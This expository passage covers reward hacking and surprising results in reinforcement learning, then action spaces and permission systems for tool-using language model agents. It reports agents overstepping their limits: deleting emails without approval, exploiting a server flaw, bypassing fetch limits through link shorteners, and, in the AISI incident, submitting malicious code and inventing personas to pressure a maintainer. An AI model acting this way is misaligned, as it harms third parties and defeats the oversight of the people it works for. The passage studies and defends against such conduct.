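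A search program in quantum optics exceeded a numerical limit. In 2014 Mario Krenn gave the program a toolbox of laboratory components, such as lasers, beam splitters and crystals that emit pairs of light particles. The program assembled them at random, calculated the result, and reported arrangements that linked the particles in complex ways. It also added useful arrangements to its toolbox as new single components, similar to options in reinforcement learning.

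Krenn allowed the program enough equipment for two pairs of particles, each with three possible shared states. He assumed no arrangement could exceed 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions, a measure of how many shared states the particles have. A week later, the program had found one with 10. Krenn had counted the states of the particles, but the program's arrangement also used the uncertainty about which crystal had produced them. After several days of discussion with his supervisor, he learned that physicists had invented a similar technique in the early 1990s, though nobody had applied it to this problem.

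### When the reward was also at fault

The reward contributed to some of these surprises but not to others:

| Case | Kind of surprise | Was the reward also at fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-seek: box surfing | Unnoticed consequence | No. The seekers really did find the hiders |
| Hide-and-seek: ramps through the wall | Fault | No |
| *Q\*bert*: blinking platforms | Fault | Partly. The faulty game also calculated the score |
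| *Q\*bert*: baiting the enemy | Accounts differ | Yes. The trick paid better than finishing the level |
| *StarCraft II*: leaving the control area | Fault | No. Winning was the right goal, but other software did the fighting |
| *StarCraft II*: recharging shields | Unnoticed consequence | Yes. It paid for damage instead of victory |
| Tic-tac-toe: the distant square | Fault | Partly. A crash counted as a win |
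| *Doom*: fireballs that go out | Fault | No |
| Robot arm: the disabled gripper | Unnoticed consequence | No |
| *NetHack*: the hallucinated Oracle | Unnoticed consequence | Yes. The check accepted a lookalike |
| Tokamak: the wrong coils | Unnoticed consequence | Yes. It left out mechanical strain |
| Walking without feet | Discovery | No |
| Move 37 | Discovery | No |
| Ten-dimensional light | Discovery | No |

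Even with a perfect reward for every task, designers would have had to deal with box surfing, the gripper and the handover in *StarCraft II*. Changing the reward can sometimes suppress such a sequence, for example by penalising seekers for standing on boxes, but only after someone has noticed it. In the discoveries, the reward worked as it should. The Go agent received its reward for winning, however it won, and a reward for playing like a human expert would have discouraged move 37.

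### Weighing the anecdotes

These stories show that surprises occur in many different environments, but not how often. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for anecdotes, received 90 submissions and published 32 of them as a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody counted the experiments in which nothing odd happened. Lehman and colleagues suggest a survey of how often researchers are surprised, but no one has yet carried one out.

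Selection also keeps many surprises out of the literature, because researchers usually fix a bug, run the experiment again and publish only the final version. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower than the collections make it seem.

*Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning to search deliberately for scoring exploits in the ice hockey video game *NHL26*, so that testers can find them before players do. As a baseline, the researchers trained an agent 20 times from different random starting points and rewarded every goal. The agent settled on a snapshot in nine runs and a backhand shot in the other eleven, all from similar positions.

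Repeated training therefore kept producing the same few strategies, which makes it a poor way to list everything an environment allows. Even if runs were independent and each had a 10% chance of finding some third exploit, 20 runs would miss it about 12% of the time. In the study's approach, human testers still have to decide whether a strategy is an exploit or a good way to score, so the count does not measure surprise.

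Surprise is hard to verify because researchers usually report it after the event. Silver told his story roughly four years after the match, and Lanctot wrote his account for the 2026 collection. A researcher may remember being more certain than they were, and an astonishing result makes a better story. Lehman and colleagues worry about the opposite error, that readers who have heard the explanation tend to think the experimenters should have seen the result coming.

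Some of these results surprised the people who designed the task even though part of the relevant knowledge already existed. Others already knew one of the *Q\*bert* tricks, specialists knew the optical technique, and the tokamak's engineers knew what would strain their machine. The designers either lacked this knowledge or did not think to use it. Asking an expert to review the action space might have prevented the problem with the coils.

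More careful testing might have caught some of the others. The *StarCraft II* researchers saw what their agents were doing as soon as they watched them, and Lehman and colleagues recommend looking at simulated solutions regularly. Box surfing would have shown up in seconds if someone had put an agent on a box, made it grab the box and told it to move. There were only three kinds of action and a handful of objects, so a patient tester could have tried most such pairings.

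That objection is weaker for the blinking platforms in *Q\*bert*, which appear only after a player completes the first level in a particular way. People had played versions of the game for decades without reporting the platforms. The *NetHack* trick required several steps in the right order, and previous agents had trained in the same environment without finding it.

The hide-and-seek experiment is more convincing than most because Baker and colleagues say which strategy they wrongly expected to be the last. The training record makes this believable, since no new strategy appeared for about 270 million games after that one. But they published the expectation together with the result, so it is a recollection and not a prediction made in advance. In the gripper experiment, by contrast, the researchers disabled the gripper because they expected this to limit the arm, so their expectation was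 part of the design before the search began.

Baker and colleagues also wrote that the possible strategies in their environment are limited and that agents will probably not get beyond the six. They released the environment's code, so anyone with enough computing power can test this prediction by training the agents for longer and looking for a seventh.

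## Agents whose actions are text, code and software tools

The hide-and-seek agents had three kinds of action, few enough for a person to test every pair. An agent built on a language model acts by producing text, some of which is computer code or requests to other software. It has far too many possible actions to test, and the number depends on what counts as a single action. Luo and colleagues class text output as a "non-standard" action space, along with actions that have parameters.

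### Tokens, tool calls and tasks

At the lowest level, a language model picks one token after another from a fixed vocabulary, often of 100,000 or more. Most tokens only add to the text that the model reads before picking the next one. A surrounding program, the harness, scans the output for tool calls. A tool call names a software function and supplies its inputs, as in "read file: report 3". The harness runs the function and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there.

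Each token is a primitive action if the agent's environment is defined as the growing text. If the environment is instead the user's computer, the primitive actions are the tool calls, because an unfinished call has no effect on the computer. A person or another program can also give the agent a whole task, which then works like an option because the agent takes many steps and stops when it has finished.

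Suppose a folder holds 12 reports, three of which are drafts marked with the word "draft", and a user asks an agent to archive the drafts. The agent has three tools: list the files, read a file, and archive a file. That makes 1 + 12 + 12 = 25 possible tool calls. The agent lists the files, reads all 12 and archives three, which takes 16 calls. If each call is 20 tokens long, and the user could have given the agent any of ten jobs, the counts are as follows:

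| Level | Choices per decision | Decisions | Possible sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 100,000 | 320 | $10^{1600}$ |
| Tool call | 25 | 16 | about $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ |
| Task | 10 | 1 | 10 |

The folder can end up in only $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ arrangements, since each of the 12 reports is either archived or not. Nearly all strings of 320 tokens contain no valid tool call. Pretraining makes such strings very unlikely, and some harnesses also mask tokens that would make a call malformed.

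The tool call is a convenient level for checking what an agent does. A harmless command and a harmful one can begin with the same tokens, while a finished call is complete enough to judge and has not yet taken effect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that the AI company runs during its tests. If a model tries to escape the test environment, the classifier blocks the call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. (Checking calls one at a time can still miss data that leaks out through a series of permitted calls.)

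A language model agent chooses its next call based on its transcript, which can grow too long for the model to read. Many harnesses then replace the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. If the summary omits something important, the Markov assumption fails. Luo and colleagues note that environments with language, memory or tools often violate this assumption.

According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told an open-source agent called OpenClaw in February 2026 to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to wait for approval before acting. The same workflow had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. On Yue's much larger real inbox, the agent started deleting emails without approval, apparently because the instruction to wait was lost when the agent's context was compacted.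 When Yue questioned it afterwards, the agent answered that it remembered the rule and had violated it. That answer suggests the instruction was not lost, although a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence.

### One task through three interfaces

With the fixed menu of three functions, the agent needs 16 steps to archive the drafts, and it sees the result of each step before choosing the next. The most harm it can do is archive the wrong reports.

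An agent with a mouse and keyboard receives a picture of the screen and replies with an action, such as a double-click at a particular point. Suppose it has to archive every report that contains the word "draft", and three of 12 reports do. Opening and closing each report and dragging those three to the archive takes 27 actions. If the desktop's search function covers the contents of files, the agent needs only four: click the search box, type "draft", select all the results and drag them to the archive. The effect of a click depends on what is on the screen where it lands, so a small error in aim can press the wrong button.

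An agent with a tool that runs code can do the job in a single call. It writes one line that searches every file in the folder for "draft" and moves the ones that match.

| Interface | Possible actions per step | Steps for this task | What else the agent can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu of three functions | 25 | 16 | Archive other reports |
| Mouse and keyboard | 4.3 trillion drags alone, on a 1,920 × 1,080 screen | 27, or 4 with the search function | Whatever a person could do at that desktop |
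| Code | About $6 \times 10^{197}$ lines of 100 characters | 1 | Whatever the account that runs the code is allowed to do |

The agent needs only one step when it writes code because the line contains a loop and a condition, the same features that let Subleq run any program. With the menu, the agent has to repeat actions and check the condition itself.

A one-line command has the same drawback as a long chunk of robot actions, because the agent can't react to anything until the whole line has run. Suppose a finished report contains the sentence "This version replaces the March draft." An agent reading the reports one by one would probably recognise it as finished, but the one-line command archives it because of the word "draft". A more careful agent would first run a command that only lists the matching reports.

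Such mistakes can do serious damage. SmarterArticles describes an example from *Overeager Coding Agents*, a 2026 study led by Yubin Qu of Griffith University, in which a coding agent assigned to clean up some files deleted every file it found, including the only copy of a login credentials file.

In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024), usually known as CodeAct, Xingyao Wang and colleagues had 17 language models act either by writing Python code or by issuing tool calls in a fixed text format. On tasks that needed several tools, code raised the success rate by up to 20 percentage points and reduced the number of actions by up to 30%. Those models are long out of date, but agents now routinely run code.

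A 2025 study, *CoAct-1*, added code to mouse and keyboard control. Its system could click or write a program at each stage, and it completed about 61% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer work. It took 10 steps on average, compared with about 15 for leading agents that worked only through the screen. The system also divided the work among several specialised models, so code may not explain all of the improvement.

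### Counting tools and measuring influence

The number of tools is a poor measure of what an agent can do. In the folder example, the single code tool can do everything the three narrow tools can do and much more. An agent with fifty more narrow tools might still be able to do less than one with the code tool. If each added tool looked something up in a different database, the agent could look up more information but could still change only which reports were in the archive.

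A code tool isn't always powerful, though. If the storeroom robot's only tool ran programs that could issue just its usual four commands, the robot could still reach only the same 21 configurations. To judge how powerful a code tool is, a designer has to know what the code can call and what permissions it runs with.

Empowerment, the measure of an agent's control over its future, takes this into account. In general it is the largest amount of information that an agent's next $H$ actions can carry into the resulting state:

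$$\mathfrak{E}_H(s) = \max_{p} \; I(A_1, \dots, A_H \,;\, S_{H+1})$$

Here $s$ is the state at step 1, $p$ is a way of choosing the $H$ actions at random, and $I$ is the mutual information, the number of bits the final state provides about the actions. When actions always work, this equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of reachable states, as before.

If the state is the contents of the folder and the agent can make 12 tool calls, its empowerment with the original three tools is $\log_2 4{,}096 = 12$ bits. Fifty more tools for reading would add nothing. A tool for deleting reports would raise the empowerment to about 19 bits, because each report could then end up in any of three conditions. A tool that could write any 1,000-byte file would add about 8,000 bits, since each byte holds eight bits.

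The ability to write a page of gibberish adds far more to an agent's empowerment than the ability to delete all 12 reports, because empowerment does not measure how much anyone would mind the results.

A real computer has too many states to list, so researchers have to estimate an agent's empowerment. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) does this from records of agents playing language games and browsing websites. The estimates correlated strongly with how well the agents did their tasks. But they reflect only the influence of the actions an agent tends to take, called effective empowerment in the paper. An agent that has a delete tool and never uses it would get a low estimate, so a low estimate does not show that the agent is unable to reach a harmful state.

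### Overstepping when both paths are open

To test whether agents choose a forbidden action, researchers need tasks in which that action works but the agent can finish the job without it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 286 such tasks in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. They started from 44 documented cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, then varied the setting, the stakes and the source of temptation.

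Each task has three parts: the user's instruction, the criteria for completing it, and a list of actions the instruction does not authorise. In one task, the user asks the agent to find out why some code won't compile and to consult a forum. The agent may read the forum, but the user has not authorised it to post there. One agent used the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code, then reported the correct fix. Zhang and colleagues count this as both completing the task and overstepping.

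The researchers ran every task with four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents took at least one listed unauthorised action in 19.2% of runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations. Among runs that completed the task, the rate was 19.1%, so completing a task does not indicate that the agent stayed within its instructions.

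| Comparison | Overstepping rates | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Low or high reasoning effort | 19.3% or 19.1% | No |
| Overstepping would or would not cause direct harm | 17.9% or 20.8% | No |
| Malicious instructions planted in the task, or ordinary pressure | 17.6% or 23.5% | Yes |
| Agent did or did not ask the user before finishing | 14.0% or 21.6% | Yes |

One possible reason for the result on planted instructions is that developers train models to resist such attacks, whereas an ordinary temptation, such as a related job next to the one assigned, looks like part of the work. The study did not test this explanation.

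It is also unclear how much asking helps. The simulated user answered every question and refused any unauthorised action that the agent proposed, so agents that asked sometimes got a direct warning. Caution might also make agents both ask more often and overstep less often. Asking was still associated with less overstepping after adjustment for the model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area.

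The harness made little difference on average, but it mattered for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which overstepped in 13.5% of runs with OpenAI's harness, 14.0% with OpenHands and 18.9% with Anthropic's. Each harness had its own standing instructions, workspace tools and way of managing the transcript, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Still, the tasks and the model were the same, so the software around a model can change which actions it chooses as well as which ones it is able to take.

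The study by Zhang and colleagues doesn't support their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to go beyond what the user authorised in one of them. The tasks are based on cases in which agents had already overstepped, and each contains a pressure meant to tempt the agent, so the rate in ordinary use could be much lower. It could also be higher in some kinds of work, because the runs had a five-minute deadline and the study counted only the unauthorised actions on each task's list. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was supposed to find a sales target in its workspace but searched outside it and read a private finance file.

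Zhang and colleagues deliberately left the unauthorised actions available and listed in advance every action they were looking for. The 19.2% therefore measures how often agents chose such actions, not how often they found something unforeseen.

### Unintended actions on real websites

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes what some Claude models did on real websites, including some belonging to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic groups the behaviour into four categories and judges the real-world impact minimal. It withheld some details to avoid exposing weaknesses in the sites.

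In one category, Claude submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes how Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, sent a local police department a tip about a homicide. The model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and left the name and contact fields empty. Anyone who lets an agent fill in web forms knows that it can submit them, so the surprise was that the model chose to submit this one.

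In another category, Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. The flaw was a fault in the environment, like the blinking platforms in *Q\*bert*, but Claude chose to use it. Before that, the agent could only send requests to the server. Its new ability to run commands resembles the change in *Super Mario World*, where players went from steering Mario to running their own code.

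Claude also worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee, and it used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. A link shortener gives a page a second address that forwards visitors to the original one. If the tool checks only the address an agent enters, its limits may not apply to the page the agent reaches. Link shorteners are harmless in themselves, but the tool's designer may have assumed that a page has only one address.

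Anthropic responded by restricting some types of internet access during testing, according to IANS. This limits what the models can do but doesn't change their tendencies. Anthropic's earlier review of its internal tests had also found faults in the environment. In the evaluations it had run inside its sandbox, a set of barriers between a test and the outside world, no model had broken through to reach outside resources. Some had used gaps left by configuration mistakes, but they hadn't compromised any outside system.

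### The July security test

A more serious incident occurred at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. The task was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent must retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full abilities.

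AISI's *Incident Report* counts 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, an agent took actions against real people or organisations outside the exercise:

| Model | Runs | Runs with such actions | Number of such actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

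Nine of 43 runs is about 21%, but the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts and materials it had left behind. The test's designers had not planned for separate runs to share information through the internet.

AISI had opened the internet connection itself, so the agents did not escape from the sandbox. Everyone knew that an agent with internet access could send messages and submit code, but AISI did not anticipate that an agent would use these abilities on real people. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, was too slow to revisit that judgement as models improved. The same set of possible actions became more dangerous because the agents had better policies for choosing among them.

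AISI's task setup also contributed. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it had to go beyond the intended scope to solve the challenge. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards more "creative" solutions. This can't be the full explanation, since agents also acted this way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed this instruction.

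Mythos 5 may have mistaken real people for part of the exercise. It had been told to attack a simulated network, and in its reasoning it called the people it targeted "personas". If this mistake were the only cause, better information should have stopped it.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They summarised the transcript as it stood just before the model submitted the malicious code, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator answering its tool calls, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

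After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. But it still attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The available actions were the same throughout, so these results are strong evidence that the behaviour came largely from the model's choices.

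The model's answers poorly predicted its tool calls, even though the same network produced both, so an assessment that relied on questions would have missed the problem. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked after similar additions, although they answered that doing so would harm real people. The size of this gap depends on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw clear evidence of a gap in just three models.

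Järviniemi and colleagues also looked at the reasoning that models wrote while they worked. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. For example, it cited a settings file for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants.

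Anthropic found something similar when it examined other security tests that had gone wrong. When it edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm. Anthropic stresses that the models in those incidents kept trying to solve their assigned exercise and sometimes tried to stop. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out a cyberattack.

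The AISI replays were simulations, and a model may have recognised them as such. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the results for this reason. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model than Mythos 5, produced no attacks. Its reasoning more often mentioned that it might be undergoing an alignment test, which the researchers think may partly explain the improvement, so the replays don't show how Opus 5.5 would act with the same tools if it believed the people were real.

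## Why permitted tools can do harm in combination

Suppose a company lets an agent read files, fetch web pages, summarise text and send email. An employee asks it for an executive summary. The agent reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry benchmarks from the web, summarises them together and emails the result to a distribution list. Every call passes its permission check, yet salary data meant for internal use has left the company.

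*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and calls the problem permission laundering. It requires neither an attacker nor a faulty tool. The checks cover whether the agent may read the file and whether it may send email, but the company's rule is about moving information from the file into an email. Removing the email tool would prevent the leak, but it would also stop the agent from sending harmless messages.

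The problem grows as tools become easier to add. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard, and users routinely combine tools from several servers in one session. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project behind the standard, therefore treats the risk as a property of the whole session.

### The smallest case

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) reduces the problem to three capabilities. Two of them, $u_1$ and $u_2$, are harmless alone, but a system that has both can obtain a forbidden third, $f$. In the salary example, $u_1$ could be access to the spreadsheet, $u_2$ the ability to email outsiders, and $f$ the ability to send salary data outside the company.

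To find out what a set of capabilities leads to, Spera computes its closure. A rule $(S, T)$ means that a system with everything in $S$ can also obtain everything in $T$. The closure of a starting set $A$, written $\text{cl}(A)$, is everything the system can obtain by applying the rules as often as it likes. The calculation starts with $C_0 = A$ and repeatedly adds the results of every rule whose conditions hold:

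$$C_{i+1} = C_i \cup \bigcup \{\, T : (S,T) \text{ is a rule and } S \subseteq C_i \,\}$$

It stops when a round adds nothing new. With the single rule $(\{u_1, u_2\}, \{f\})$, one round is enough:

| Starting set | Closure | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| $\{u_1\}$ | $\{u_1\}$ | Yes |
| $\{u_2\}$ | $\{u_2\}$ | Yes |
| $\{u_1, u_2\}$ | $\{u_1, u_2, f\}$ | No |

Two safe sets can therefore combine into an unsafe one. This could not happen if every rule had only one condition, because any chain of rules leading to $f$ would then start from a single capability, which would be unsafe by itself.

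Adding a capability never shrinks the closure, so every subset of a safe set is also safe. A designer can therefore describe all the unsafe sets by listing only the minimal ones. An unsafe set is minimal if removing any single capability makes it safe, which the designer can check by recomputing the closure without each capability in turn. But the list can be long. If a forbidden result takes ten subtasks, and either of two tools can do each subtask, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ minimal unsafe sets.

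Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new. Logicians described the same kind of inference in the 1970s, and security researchers have long studied how people gain access by combining privileges. The closure is quick to compute because the capabilities and rules are fixed. If actions can create new objects and rights, no general method can decide whether a right will leak.

Closure also treats every capability as permanent. This is reasonable for information, since an agent can't easily forget a salary it has read. It works less well for the storeroom, where the door closes when the robot steps off the plate. Even if a crate couldn't hold the plate down, a closure would combine "the robot can open the door" with "the robot can stand in cell 4" and wrongly include "the robot can get in".

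A more serious limit is that someone has to write the rules. A designer who has never thought about link shorteners won't include a rule for combining one with a web-fetching tool to reach a blocked page. Even a correctly computed closure will then omit that route.

### How often tasks need several capabilities together

Spera also looked for joint dependencies in 900 records of tool use from two public collections. An automatic rule marked a record if it contained a capability that required several others together.

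| Collection | Records | With a joint dependency |
|---|---|---|
| ToolBench G3 | 500 | 47.4% |
| TaskBench DAG | 400 | 36.5% |
| Both | 900 | 42.6% |

Two people labelled a tenth of the records by hand. On ToolBench they agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement that corrects for chance) of 0.81. Their agreement does not show that the automatic rule was accurate, and Spera concedes that the rule might count too many or too few. For TaskBench, the collection's own diagrams of tool dependencies provided a better check. A planned repeat on two more collections had not produced results when the paper appeared.

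Spera has a commercial interest in the subject. The paper lists an affiliation with the company Minerva CQ and states that a provisional patent covers its methods.

The 42.6% figure measures joint dependencies and doesn't estimate how often they lead to something forbidden. In Spera's illustration, a travel agent needs both a price and visa clearance before it can book a flight, which is a harmless joint dependency. The figure does suggest that such dependencies are common in tool use, so a designer can't dismiss the three-capability example as a rare case.

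### Letting data lose destinations but never gain them

ChainCaps, the system that Jiang and colleagues built, does not require a list of dangerous combinations. It is a program that sits between the agent and its tools and keeps track of where each piece of data may go. Every piece carries a list of permitted destinations, called its budget. A destination can be as specific as one folder or one web address. When a tool combines several pieces of data, the result keeps only the destinations that all of them share:

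$$B(y) = \text{Pass}(t) \cap B(x_1) \cap \dots \cap B(x_k)$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_k$ are the inputs, $y$ is the output, and $B$ gives the permitted destinations of each. $\text{Pass}(t)$ is the longest list that the output of tool $t$ may have. If that places no further limit, the salary example works out as follows:

| Data | Permitted destinations |
|---|---|
| Salary spreadsheet | The user's screen |
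| Web benchmarks | The user's screen, email, other websites |
| Summary of both | The user's screen |

Before any call with an outside effect, ChainCaps checks that the destination is on the list for every piece of data that contributed to the call. The agent can show the summary to the employee but can't email it, though it could email a summary of the benchmarks alone. An operator can make an exception by issuing a single-use signed token.

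Without such an exception, data can reach a destination only if data from each of its original sources was allowed to go there. Each step takes an intersection of the allowed destinations, which can remove destinations but never add one. No chain of tools, however long, can therefore restore a destination that a source lacked, and nobody has to examine the chains one by one.

Giving each piece of data a single secrecy level would be less precise than listing its permitted destinations. With ten possible destinations there are 1,024 different lists, and a four-level scale can distinguish only four of them. Each list needs only ten yes-or-no marks.

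Tracking data gets harder once it enters the language model, because nobody can say which parts of the transcript influenced a given sentence. ChainCaps assumes that all of them did. After the agent reads the salary file, anything it writes may go only to the screen, so it cannot send even an email about lunch. When Jiang and colleagues cleared this restriction at the start of each new task, the false alarm rate on a set of difficult but harmless tasks fell from 45% to 20%.

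### Testing ChainCaps

Jiang and colleagues tested ChainCaps on 82 tasks. In 56 of them, restricted data could end up somewhere it should not, for instance because a document contained planted instructions. The other 26 were harmless. Five models attempted every task three times with ChainCaps and three times without it.

| Model | Harmful completions without ChainCaps | Harmful completions with ChainCaps | Harmless tasks completed with ChainCaps |
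|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 3.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 3.6% | 96% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% | 0% | 96% |

Newer models have replaced these, but the rule does not depend on the model. The remaining failures clustered where ChainCaps could not fully track the data, such as when an agent wrote a script and ran it later, or passed data from one shell command to another. The rates without ChainCaps are weak evidence about ordinary office work, since the researchers chose tasks likely to produce this kind of failure.

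They counted a run as harmful if restricted data reached a destination outside its list. The main test therefore took the lists for granted, and a separate test varied the quality of the descriptions that tell ChainCaps what each tool reads, sends and passes on:

| Who or what guided the tool descriptions | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 100% | 100% |
| A checklist | 90.9% | 100% |
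| Nobody (naive descriptions) | 27.3% | 50% |

These percentages match 11, 10 and 3 attacks blocked out of 11, so this test may have been small. The difference is still large, and the naive descriptions let most attacks through while stopping half of the harmless work. Typical mistakes include leaving out a data source and understating what a tool does. The guarantee is sound, but it is of little use to an operator who doesn't know what a tool can do.

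### When every source is harmless

Sending combined information only to destinations allowed for every source doesn't help if the recipient may see every source. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to process a weekly expense report. The agent finds a restaurant charge, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact card showing that the lunch guest recruits for a competitor, and a web search for "non-compete validity". It then mentions in its report to the user's manager that the user may be looking for another job.

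If the manager had permission to see each of these records, the manager would be on all four lists, and ChainCaps would let the report through. The forbidden conclusion appears in none of the records, so none of their labels covers it.

Qiao and colleagues built 1,000 artificial tasks of this kind. Each task required information from two to five tools, whose results together supported a sensitive conclusion that the task did not need. No single result was meant to be enough to support that conclusion. Six models completed 98.0% of the tasks on average and revealed the conclusion in 88.6%. The latter rate was 78.7% when the conclusion depended on two sources and 93.4% when it depended on five.

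Every task contained such a trap, so the figures don't measure how often this happens in real use. But the models rarely left out a conclusion just because the task didn't need it. Telling them to leave out unneeded conclusions helped only somewhat. With four models that reasoned before answering, the most effective of three instructions reduced leakage from 81.4% to 69.8%.

To prevent this with rules, someone would have to specify in advance which conclusions are sensitive and which facts support them, so the problem of listing the combinations returns. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources and identified limiting aggregation, the piecing together of separately permitted information, as one of the main unsolved problems.

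### Policies for a whole session

*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that checks an agent's whole set of tools before a session begins. Each tool has a policy that specifies the most sensitive data the tool handles, whether it can send data out, and which parts of the network it may run in. The system merges the policies by taking the strictest value of each item, and refuses a set of tools whose policies conflict.

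Checking the tools in pairs would not be enough. If one tool may run in zones A and B, another in B and C, and a third in A and C, every pair shares a zone but no zone allows all three. A person could review 32 tools one by one, but they form 4,960 groups of three.

The system also records the most sensitive data the agent has accessed during the session. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent queries employee salaries and then tries to upload a file to the cloud. The system blocks the upload and ends the session.

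Schneider and colleagues applied the advance check to 32 tools governed by 16 policies:

| Mode | Pairs of policies refused | Groups of three refused |
|---|---|---|
| Strict: every tool must have clearance for the most sensitive data involved | 79.2% | 95.5% |
| Looser: tools with different clearances can work together, but sensitive data must stay inside | 42.5% | 60.5% |

The system can't tell dangerous combinations from useful ones, so a high refusal rate is not evidence of safety. In strict mode, an agent could not have both the file reader and the shell (a tool for running system commands), though coding agents routinely use them together. In both modes, the email policy is incompatible with every other policy. This would stop the salary agent from ever starting work, but it would also stop an assistant that reads a staff wiki and emails a colleague about it.

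The check also depends on the catalogue's labels. The catalogue labels the shell internal-only, although a shell command can upload a file unless something else blocks the connection. In the looser mode, the system allows the shell and the file reader together. Schneider and colleagues demonstrated the runtime part on three scenarios and did not measure how agents perform real tasks under either mode.

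### Policies for a single task

Google's Sapien system starts from the user's request. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool for sending money. An agent needs the tool when a user writes "refund the person who sent me money last week", but using it when the request is "summarize my inbox" would be theft. A fixed permission has to allow both uses or forbid both.

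In Sapien, a language model writes a new policy for each task, based only on the request and the tools' documentation. The policy describes permitted sequences of calls. For the refund, the agent must list the transactions first. It may then send money only to someone who paid the user in the past week, and only an amount that appears in the list. If the agent tries anything else, Sapien blocks the call and returns the reason, so the agent can correct itself.

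Developers already want rules about the order in which agents act. *FAVA* (2026) examined public code repositories that contain instructions for AI agents and found such rules in 90% of them, for example to run the tests before committing code. An agent can ignore a written instruction, but Sapien checks each call before it runs.

Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien on 108 long tasks involving files and common business software. Agents completed nearly the same share of tasks with a policy as without one, within four percentage points. To measure protection, the researchers assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checked whether any permitted sequence of calls would achieve the attacker's goal. Sapien's policies ruled out 64.6% of 212 attacks, compared with 32.4% for a plain list of the tools each task needs. Sapien increased the average task time from 548 to 679 seconds,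 mostly because of the time spent writing the policy.

Most of the attacks that Sapien missed depended on the meaning of what the agent wrote. If a user asks for a summary of interview feedback, a policy can specify the file name but can't reliably prevent the agent from changing a rejection to "strong hire". A vague request such as "handle my inbox" also produces a broad policy, and the model that writes the policies can make mistakes. For tools that run arbitrary code, checking a call's inputs does not reveal what the program will do, so the researchers blocked the Python tool in their tests.

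Sapien might not stop the salary leak either. If the employee asked the agent to email the summary, the policy would have to allow reading the file and sending the message. Sapien's limits come from the user's request, while those in ChainCaps are attached to the data. However, ChainCaps has no rule that a refund must match an earlier payment. Tiffany and colleagues suggest that rules about disclosing data could complement theirs, but they did not test the combination.

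Blocking tool calls can also cause harm, because some actions have to follow others. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a calendar agent that moves a work meeting to make room for a medical appointment and reveals the reason when it emails a colleague. Forbidding email after the agent has read the calendar would keep the appointment private, but the agent couldn't tell the colleague the new time.

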